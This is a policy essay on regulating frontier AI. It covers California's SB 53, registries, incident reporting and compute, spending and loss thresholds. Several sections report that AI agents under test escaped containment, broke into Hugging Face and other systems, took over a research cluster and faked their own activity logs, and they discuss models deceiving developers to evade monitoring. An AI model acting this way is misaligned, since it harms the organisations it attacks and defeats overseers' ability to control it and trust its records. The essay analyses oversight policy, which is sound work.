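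Gathering information first makes sense when laws are hard to amend and the reports are likely to be informative. Suppose a legislature can regulate either released models or internal use, and thinks each equally likely to be the main source of harm. If it chooses now and needs four years to correct a mistake, it will spend an average of two years without the right rule. If it collects reports for a year and they settle the question, it loses only that year. But if the reports have only an even chance of settling the question, waiting also leads to an average delay of two years, made up of one year for the reports and half of the two-year average delay from guessing. And if the legislature could correct a mistake within a year, guessing now would lead to an average delay of six months, so waiting would be the worse choice.

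*Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. The companies have most of the technical knowledge, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write the next law. Members of Singer's group have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California emergency office that receives reports under the law, so they are well informed but have a stake in the matter.

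### Six sources of information

A visibility mechanism is any rule or practice that gives a regulator information about AI development. The six main mechanisms cover different stages of development, so what a regulator learns from each could support a different target for regulation.

| Mechanism | Stage it shows best | A finding that could change the choice of target |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of models | Training, as described at release | Cheap models match expensive ones, which favours capability tests over compute thresholds |
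| Published safety frameworks | All stages, but only as plans | Companies with similar models take very different precautions, which favours regulating developers |
| Release reports | Testing and release | New models repeatedly show dangerous capabilities, which favours regulating models |
| Incident reports | Whichever stage the incident happened in | Most incidents happen in hospitals and banks, which favours regulating uses, or inside the developer, which favours regulating development |
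| Whistleblower reports | Any stage, including what managers conceal | Managers overrule their safety staff, which favours regulating developers |
| Access for outside evaluators | Testing and internal use | Models evade the company's monitoring before release, which favours regulating development |

### Registration

Registering a model means telling a government agency that the model exists and what is known about it. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that states have relied on registration for more than two thousand years, beginning with land records and compulsory surnames that made people easier to tax. Americans must register cars, pesticides and medical devices, but no national registry covers AI models. New York's RAISE Act provides for a register of large developers but not of their models.

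Hadfield thinks the usual ways of studying a technology don't work well on frontier models. A regulator can buy a car and take it apart, and an inventor who wants a patent has to disclose how the invention works. AI companies rely on trade secrets rather than patents, and academics can't afford to reproduce the largest models. Even the developers can't fully predict their models' behaviour. When researchers trained one model on insecure code, it began advising people with unhappy marriages to hire a hitman.

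In July 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry. Before deploying one of its most advanced models in a country, a developer would disclose the model's size, training compute, amount and sources of data, and test history, along with what the developer knew about its capabilities and risks. The model would not have to pass any test. The information would go only to the government, which could penalise false or incomplete entries. The initial threshold was just above the size of GPT-4, then the largest model available. They chose it to mark the limit of the government's knowledge, and did not mean that smaller models were safe.

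Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. This would give foreign developers a reason to register, and it would let the government stop sales quickly by suspending a registration. That power makes the proposal more than an information rule, because someone would have to write the grounds for suspension, and those would amount to a safety standard.

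A model would also enter the registry late. The duty to register begins when a developer wants to deploy the model, and by then the developer could have been using it internally for months.

### Frameworks and release reports

Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, a large developer must review its safety framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. It may black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what it removed and keep the full version for five years.

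The frameworks must address internal use and company governance as well as release, so they cover more stages than any other public document, but they contain only plans. The California Assembly committee that analysed the bill noted that it set no specific standards for the disclosures. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

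A published intention is still useful, because outsiders can compare it with what the company does. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without the safeguards its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group could make that accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework. The accusation mattered legally because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks.

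Release reports give more detail about particular models. A developer has to publish one before or at the same time as the release, so the public may learn of a danger only on the day the model goes on sale. The company also writes the report itself. In September 2026 the Midas Project said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A company does not have to publish a report for a model it never releases.

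### Incident reports

Incident reports have an advantage over frameworks and release reports, because they concern things that have actually gone wrong. Their value depends on what counts as an incident. SB 53 has four categories, and three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
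- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Under SB 53, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless somebody got hurt.

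Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the categories to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents built on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody died or was injured, so only the deception category could apply. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, so the exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably did not apply. But public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and it was hard to argue that a break-in with limited damage had materially raised the risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

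California's officials came to a similar view. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article on the local news site Mission Local. Later that month, outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This finding is much better evidence of deception, though it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. It also illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint, that the law makes a report depend on facts only an investigation can establish.

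They would require companies to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone was harmed. An agency could adjust the list by regulation as it learned which events mattered. To reduce the burden, a company could send a brief notice during an emergency and the details afterwards.

A required SB 53 report contains only the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. To decide what to regulate, a legislator would also want to know how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to notice the escape, and whether it had ignored earlier warnings. A weak test environment could justify rules on testing, while ignored warnings would better support rules on how the company is run.

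### Whistleblowers and outside evaluators

An employee can reveal at any stage what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects only some employees, and Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed the group. The law protects people responsible for safety risks, so an engineer on another team who comes across a danger may not be covered.

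In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The resignation got a great deal of attention, but a general warning gives officials less to investigate than a report about a particular model or decision. Whistleblowers also can't report what nobody in the company has noticed, and some of the hacking by AI agents that came to light in 2026 had gone undetected for months.

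Outside evaluators can look for such things themselves. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the Hugging Face incident with access to OpenAI's systems, and their report is the most detailed public account of what the agents did. But OpenAI restricted the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. The report therefore covers the models in detail but includes little of the information about the company that a legislature would need to decide whether to regulate developers as well as models.

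An evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

### What SB 53 tells the state

The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and large developers' summaries of the risks from internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office has to review only reports from developers.

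The summaries may be the most useful information the state gets, because they concern models that outsiders can't see. But the office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The statute allows it to send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but has no similar provision for the summaries. All three are exempt from public records requests. Legislators may therefore never see the information most relevant to regulating internal use.

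From 1 January 2027, the office must also publish a yearly report that combines information from the incidents it has reviewed and omits the companies' names. Few companies have trained models above the law's threshold, so the office may have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine the law's scope. The department must consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of academics, companies and other interested parties. It must also consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

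This procedure is sensible for a threshold that goes out of date, but it does much less for a legislature that has chosen the wrong target. The California Department of Technology has to review three definitions, which do not include "critical safety incident", the one that failed in the summer of 2026. Only the legislature can adopt the department's recommendations. The first review also had unlucky timing, because the department said it would consider only comments sent before 1 June 2026, about six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

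### California from the veto to the November recommendations

In August 2024 eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom about SB 1047 and called the dangers that motivated it "hypothetical". In September Newsom vetoed the bill, which included a shutdown requirement and compulsory yearly outside audits. He then convened the experts who wrote the California Report, published in June 2025, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53. The new law still addressed catastrophic risks but replaced most of the safety requirements with disclosure. Brookings describes California's approach as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence base for later regulation.

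SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first serious test came that summer. The public learned about the incidents in this order:

| Date in 2026 | What became known | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, the victim |
| 21 July | The agents ran on OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased | OpenAI |
| Late August | Many agents had coordinated the attack and faked activity logs | METR and Redwood, with OpenAI's permission |
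| By early September | Agents at Anthropic and Meta had also acted without authorisation | The companies |
| Early September | OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters |

None of this came from a report that SB 53 required. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

On 18 September Newsom signed an order directing state agencies to recommend changes to the law. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives as its background "revelations" that AI agents had hacked companies and that individuals had apparently tried to make biological weapons with AI products. It asked for advice by 16 November on four changes:

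- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers;
- having such organisations verify the developers' frameworks, reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like the recent ones.

The order also set deadlines in 2027 for carrying out two new laws on AI auditors, but it put no new duties on AI companies. Some of its ideas had been in the bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

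The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI developers and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design better AI. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the plan.

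Several recommendations would fix the visibility mechanisms. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. The state would license auditors and might assign them to companies, so that auditors would not depend on developers for their next job. In December legislators took up many of the same ideas in AB 1 and SB 27.

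The public record indicates that company disclosures, outside investigators and the press influenced policy, rather than legally required reports. SB 53's reports are confidential, so one may have influenced officials privately. But the governor's order relies on incidents that were already public, and a state official said the best-known one did not have to be reported.

SB 53 may still have helped a little. The August hearing could examine a specific definition and find it too narrow, which is easier than starting from nothing. The episode also supports Anderljung and colleagues' claim that information can change the target. SB 53 focused on released models and on disasters that had already happened, and it covered internal use mainly through confidential summaries. After the summer, California's experts recommended oversight from training onwards. But California got the information partly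 by luck, because Hugging Face detected the attack and chose to announce it.

### Objections and what California suggests about them

Some critics worry that gathering evidence will replace acting on it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes a varied group of policymakers and researchers who generally want to avoid strong commitments until the evidence is compelling, and notes that they don't always offer substantive recommendations when they call for evidence. California's record gives this worry some support. When the November recommendations came out, almost 26 months after the veto of SB 1047, the state still did not require frontier developers to have audits. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have brought state policy forward by about two years.

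Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. His claim is only partly convincing. The bill's safety protocols and audits might have helped, but its requirement to assess a model before use exempted evaluations, and OpenAI's agents escaped during one. Enacting the bill in 2024 would have put stronger rules in place but might still have left this gap.

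Defenders of SB 53 can also reply that disclosure was what California's politics would accept in 2025, a point that Stanford Law School makes too, though it is critical of the law. A better answer to the danger of delay would be to decide in advance what rules will follow from what evidence. For instance, a law could require outside testing once a model has broken into another organisation's systems. SB 53 has no such provision. The office that receives its reports has no power to tighten the rules in response, and the law's yearly review ends in a recommendation.

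Any system in which companies describe themselves is prone to selective reporting. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter lies better than omissions. Arnold and Llerena add that, when disclosure is voluntary, a company that publishes an embarrassing incident attracts scrutiny that a quieter rival avoids. Compulsory reporting reduces this unfairness, but without minimum testing standards it would reward companies for testing less, as a capability trigger can.

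The objection I find hardest for the information-first view to meet would be that a regulator must already choose whom and what to ask.

SB 53 requires companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report deaths, injuries and deception, because legislators expected those companies and events to matter. The incidents of 2026 fell outside these reporting requirements. Hadfield's registry would also have a threshold, and developers would have to provide information about a model only when they wanted to deploy it.

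Asking the wrong company for information does less harm than restricting the wrong one. A form that takes a week to complete does little damage if the company turns out to be harmless, so a legislature can ask many more companies than it would be willing to regulate heavily. Arnold and Llerena make a similar point about incidents, arguing that light reporting duties can cover a wider range of events. This is a good reason to require reports from many companies, but SB 53 did the opposite by setting a very high threshold for a very short report.

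Even complete information might not settle the choice. Responses to the OpenAI incident focused on different targets. Representative Ro Khanna called for a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning, the kind of training he blamed for the incident. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI emphasised compulsory audits of companies, and Newsom, in his order, asked about a kill switch for models. The November recommendations proposed duties on the company, its models and its research together, rather than choosing one.

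### A break-in during the second month

Suppose that in the second month of internal use, an agent running on the example developer's model escapes from a test and copies files from another company's servers. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $200,000.

The company's model is too small for SB 53 to apply, so the company would not have to report the break-in, and its employees would lack the law's whistleblower protection. If the threshold for Hadfield's registry had stayed just above GPT-4, the company would probably have to register the model, but only before selling access a month or more later. It would then have to disclose what it knew about the model's risks, including the break-in. The start-up would have to check that the model was registered before buying access, but it would not learn about the break-in from the confidential entry.

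If the company had already begun training the model's larger successor, it would be a frontier developer under SB 53. It still would not have to report the break-in, because the law encourages but does not require reports about smaller models. If the successor had broken in instead, the company could argue, as in the Hugging Face case, that the incident fitted none of the four categories. The state would then depend on the victim to notice the missing files and say so publicly.

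## Do compute and spending thresholds catch the right models and companies?

The example developer would not have to report its agent's break-in, because its model used only about a third of the compute at which SB 53 begins to apply. This matters because, by late 2026, it is no longer reasonable to expect such a model to be much worse at breaking into systems than one above the threshold, although it was in 2023. A fixed threshold can now miss capable models while catching ordinary ones.

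### Capability that pre-training does not explain

Legislators chose compute because larger training runs had reliably produced better models. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that nearly every frontier law then in force or in draft depended on that trend continuing. He wrote just after reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers can improve these models without a bigger pre-training run, by giving them more reinforcement learning and by having them use more compute on each question.

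In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared several OpenAI models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability and o1 scored 142.5, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI had scaled up pre-training, scored 137, less than o1.

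The scale is a modified version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates ability from questions of different difficulty. The unofficial notes page *Epoch AI* describes Anthropic's version as covering about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the scores, and the exact gaps between them should be read with some caution. The ordering is less doubtful, since o1 was clearly better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming.

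These figures are less of a problem for a compute threshold than they might seem. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so a developer could not get under the threshold by moving compute there from pre-training. Caputo worried that the EU AI Act's phrase "cumulative compute" would have to be read very broadly to cover reasoning models. The Commission's later guidelines partly addressed this concern by counting training that follows the first run. Neither law counts the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions.

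Pre-training didn't stall, although Caputo also reported signs that it was running out of good data. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 both kept falling. Compute thresholds have weakened mostly because developers learned to get more capability from each operation. Kaplan says this kind of algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years.

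### Four routes below a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos, who wrote *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, identified four ways for a developer to reach frontier capability without crossing a training threshold. *Beyond Training* lists them:

- fine-tune a smaller model that somebody has already trained;
- reuse components of existing models;
- enlarge a trained model and continue training it, which is called model expansion;
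- let a modest model use far more computing than usual each time it runs.

Good counting rules can account for fine-tuning and expansion, at least when one company does all the work. If a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later adds 4 × 10^25, the total under SB 53 is 1.1 × 10^26. Reuse is harder to count. When developers distill a large parent model into a small one, they may leave the parent's training out of the Commission's count. A company could use 8 × 10^25 operations to train a parent that it never sells and 8 × 10^24 for the small model that customers use. The small model would fall below the European threshold, even if it had most of the parent's ability.

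Thresholds based on training compute can't account for the compute a model uses when it runs. *Beyond Training* found that the EU Act, the 2023 executive order and Britain's emerging approach all left this out. It suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length and tries repeatedly. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration and may not hold for every task. Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise, as when a program tries to break into a server.

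The cost of this route depends on how many questions someone needs answered. Running the example developer's 400-billion-parameter model takes about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so a long attempt of 10,000 tokens would take 8 × 10^15 operations and a thousand such attempts would take 8 × 10^18. At the rental price and 50% utilisation used earlier for training, that is about four and a half hours on one H100 chip, or $8. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training, so the real price might be several times higher. That would still be trivial for a criminal who needed one working attack. But a company with 100 million customers couldn't afford a thousand attempts at every question and would rather train a better model.

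### Claude and the 10^26 line

Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. Many had used considerably less. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, a member of Anthropic's staff then confirmed that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other later training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models.

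This matters a lot under SB 53 because the law uses its threshold of 10^26 operations twice. A company has duties only if it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the threshold, and most of those duties concern only its models above the threshold.

| Duty under SB 53 | Companies that have it | Models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Do not retaliate against protected whistleblowers | Any with a model above 10^26 | Foundation models of any size |
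| Report critical safety incidents | Any with a model above 10^26 | Only those above 10^26 |
| Publish a report at release | Any with a model above 10^26 | Only those above 10^26 |
| Publish and follow a risk framework | Those that also had revenue above $500 million | Only those above 10^26 |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Those that also had revenue above $500 million | Only those above 10^26 |

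Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and four others with 6 × 10^25 each. The large model makes it a frontier developer, and its whistleblower protection covers all five models. But it can release the four smaller models without a report, and it doesn't have to report incidents involving them. If it had trained only those four, nothing in the table would apply. Companies can voluntarily include smaller models in their frameworks, but the legal minimum could leave out most of a leading company's releases.

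The European threshold is ten times lower and probably catches more of these models, since "considerably less" than 10^26 can still be well above 10^25. But Kaplan did not give a figure for each model, so outsiders can't tell how many were close to the European threshold.

Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. CSIS used Epoch AI's outside tracking to count the models above the two thresholds in May 2026. If outsiders have overestimated other companies' training compute too, SB 53 covers even fewer models than those counts suggest.

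### A line that stands still

Ho and co-authors estimated in December 2025, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In other words, a developer needs about one-sixth of the compute to reach a given capability a year later. If a capability takes C operations today, after t years it takes

C ÷ 6^t

A tenfold reduction takes ln 10 ÷ ln 6, or 1.29 years (about 15 months). The table applies this rate to a capability that initially needs 10^26 operations, using the rental price from Heim and Koessler's estimates.

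| Time elapsed | Operations needed | Approximate chip rental |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10^26 | $70 million |
| 6 months | 4.1 × 10^25 | $29 million |
| 15 months | 1 × 10^25 | $7 million |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.9 million |

The sixfold rate is an uncertain average. With threefold progress a year, the tenfold reduction would take about 25 months, and with tenfold progress it would take 12. Some improvements may also help only very large runs, in which case the bottom row overstates what a small company could do. But even threefold progress is fast compared with legislation. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. At the sixfold rate, by January 2027 a developer could use 10^25 operations to train a model as capable as one that took 10^26 when he signed it.

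The same arithmetic shows that whether SB 53 covers the example developer has little to do with how capable its model is. Training with 3.6 × 10^25 operations in December 2026 would produce a model roughly as capable as one trained with 10^26 in May. The law therefore doesn't cover the example developer, even though it covered a developer whose equally capable model was just over the 10^26 threshold seven months earlier.

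More companies cross any fixed compute or spending threshold over time, because budgets grow and chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. About eighteen had passed 10^25 by May 2026, so the total would have to double about once a year to reach even 103. It may not grow that fast if developers can get the same results from smaller training runs, as Anthropic's figures suggest they have been doing.

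Many of the models that cross 10^25 in 2028 will be ordinary for that year. Whether a law should cover them depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger is a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, that ability is just as dangerous when fifty companies have it, so the threshold should fall by a factor of six each year. If the danger comes mainly from abilities that nobody has studied or defended against yet, only the leading models matter, and the threshold should rise with them. Measuring compute more accurately can't resolve this old disagreement over the two meanings of "frontier".

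I would not use one number for both purposes. A threshold that keeps falling to cover the same ability soon covers hobbyists. Between August 2024, when the EU Act entered into force, and December 2026, sixfold annual progress would have lowered the equivalent of its 10^25 threshold to about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, or around $110,000 of chip rental. A regulator can't supervise everyone who has that much to spend, so at some point protection has to come from defences against the ability rather than from duties on each developer that has it.

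### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had written and shared with a few congressional offices. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, asked on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

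"Eventually" is important in that sentence, because the line was far from covering most of Silicon Valley in May, when about eighteen models were above 10^25. Most AI start-ups adapt other companies' models and will never carry out a run of that size. But the chips for such a run cost about $7 million, which a well-funded start-up could already afford, and the price is falling. Sacks is right that a fixed line at 10^25 would reach companies its drafters did not have in mind. How much harm this would do depends on the duties. Publishing a short report costs a start-up little, but hiring an outside evaluator could be expensive. A separate test of company size for the expensive duties, such as those in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, would answer most of his objection.

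Safety advocates attacked the same draft for being too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a court before blocking a dangerous model. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override many state laws on frontier AI, so stronger rules would have to come from Congress.

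Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics over the following weekend. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his reply and rejects most of it. Cimino grouped the criticism under state preemption, the blocking of models, risk thresholds and updates. On risk thresholds, he defended a level of harm taken from California law. California's compute threshold is 10^26, so Anthropic can't have taken its 10^25 threshold from there.

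Hashim and Sacks want opposite things from the bill, but a rigid statute would serve both badly. Any threshold Congress sets in 2027 will probably be wrong by 2029, so letting officials raise or lower it matters more than whether it starts at 10^25 or 10^26. The FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise its thresholds, which would help Sacks's start-ups but not the people worried about small, efficient models.

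### Relative thresholds

A law could avoid some of this by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far, for instance by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute. Kumar and Manning estimated that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would give the regulator a stable workload and keep start-ups exempt as the leading companies' training runs grow.

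A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run works only if the regulator knows how large that run was. If outsiders estimated it at 5 × 10^26 operations when the true figure was 2 × 10^26, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25 rather than 2 × 10^25, and models between the two would wrongly escape the law. Kaplan's remark about inflated estimates suggests that this kind of error is quite likely. Developers would also have trouble planning, because a rival's secret run could change whether the law applied to them.

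A relative line could also stop covering models that are as capable as before. If one company used 10^27 operations to train a disappointing model, the line would rise to 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. A line relative to the best performance would avoid this, and the EU Act's definition already refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models. But like other capability triggers, such a line would take effect too late to impose duties on training.

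### Spending and revenue

Kaplan's disclosure strengthens the case for looking at the company's spending. The chips for the example developer's training run cost under 2% of its annual research budget. The rest went on things such as staff, experiments and failed runs, from which the company learned how to make the successful run so cheap. Training compute therefore leaves out much of the effort that produces an advanced model, while a spending threshold counts it. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

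The number of frontier companies has also stayed small. Caputo expected that if scaling up pre-training stopped yielding gains, many more companies would produce frontier models and regulators could no longer rely on knowing which companies were in the lead. Nearly two years later, Senator Becker still described the targets of SB 27 as the five fastest-moving labs.

Spending thresholds work less well for companies that later repeat the leaders' work cheaply, as Ball and Ramakrishnan admit. Costs probably fall more slowly than the sixfold yearly rate suggests, because salaries don't fall that fast. Still, a company that spends $150 million in 2028 might build what took $1 billion in 2026. A threshold of $100 million, as in AB 1, would catch that company but would also cover more firms that never build anything dangerous.

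A spending threshold would also cover a developer that spent $1.5 billion and produced a mediocre model, and would give it the same duties as the market leader. This is tolerable if the duties are to secure its systems and report its results, because a large company can afford that and the reports would soon show that it posed little risk. Limits on its research would be harder to justify.

Revenue, which misses companies that have nothing to sell yet, is better suited to setting the size of fines.

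### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pre-training loss going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. The limits he proposed were voluntary, but a legislature could use the same measurements to trigger regulation.

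To calculate the loss, a developer gives the model N tokens of text and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p

perplexity = e^loss

If the model gives the right token a probability of one-eighth every time, its loss is 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

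A threshold on loss has an advantage over one on compute because it measures the result of pre-training rather than the resources used. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations, its model still meets the threshold, so regulators don't have to lower the threshold by a factor of six each year to keep up with more efficient training. Developers can also forecast loss before a run, and Kaplan agrees that loss helps to predict how strong a model will be after pre-training.

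Kaplan nevertheless raises three objections to relying on loss. First, it ignores reinforcement learning, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 shows. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, Kaplan thinks developers could easily game the measure by changing the training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as good. Third, a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments in which models practise tasks for reward, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

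The gaming objection is the most serious one for a law, because a developer might be able to worsen its loss figure on purpose without making its model less capable, whereas cutting compute usually reduces capability. The objection about GPT-4.5 and o3 matters less if the number is used only to trigger testing. A limit works only if the number ranks models correctly near the frontier, but a low threshold for testing could cover both models, and the test results could then be used to distinguish them.

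Kaplan points out that each lab measures loss on its own data, so the heights of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves can't be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). A regulator could fix this by measuring every model's loss on the same unpublished text, per character rather than per token because companies divide text into tokens differently. But it couldn't stop a developer from training a model to do badly on that kind of text.

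Kaplan would track three other measures alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds how AI agents are overseen and how labs divide their computing between activities. These measures are more closely tied to the dangers people fear than any count of operations is. But they become available late, the companies produce them, and a capability trigger can give developers a reason to test less. They would work better as a second step after a simple filter than as the test of whether a law applies.

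On present evidence, the best choice for that filter is to cover any company with high research spending and any other developer whose model passes a compute threshold near 10^25 floating-point operations. The spending test would catch leaders whose models have become cheap to train, including the example developer, while the compute test would catch a newcomer with one very large run. Newcomers' first duties should be light, since many newcomers will be harmless. The law would still miss an efficient newcomer below both thresholds.

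### Evidence that would settle the question

*Trust but Verify* treats the choice of which companies SB 53 should cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The law's scope depends on the training compute of a developer's models, but SB 53 does not require developers to publish that figure. The California Department of Technology will therefore review the definitions largely using outside estimates, and Kaplan says estimates of this kind have been too high.

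A better record would list every model trained with more than about 10^24 operations, along with its total training compute, its developer's research spending and its results on tests run by outsiders under the same conditions. Those tests would have to give every model the same large amount of compute to work with. A small model that can find a software flaw in a thousand attempts would look harmless if testers let it try only once.

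With that record, a regulator could take a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help, and count the models below each proposed threshold that had it and the models above the threshold that lacked it. If nearly all the capable models came from companies spending over $1 billion, a spending threshold would be enough for the time being. If some came from small companies, the important number would be the delay between the first developer to reach the ability and the first to do so for under $100 million. A three-year delay would give governments time to prepare defences while they supervised a handful of firms. If the delay were only six months, no threshold on developers would keep the ability under supervision for long.

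## Does serious harm occur before release?

A threshold settles which companies a law covers, but not when their duties begin. Models can harm outsiders before release. In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems. These incidents greatly weakened the case for a law that applies only from release and leaves out training and testing. People still disagree about how serious the harm is, and whether it calls for rules on AI development or only for better security.

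### July to September 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the break-in at Hugging Face remains the most severe case the company has identified. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. The agents also took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

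The model mainly responsible for the incident was an internal research prototype. OpenAI (2026) added to its first statement that this model "was never intended for public release". A duty that begins at release would therefore never have applied to it.

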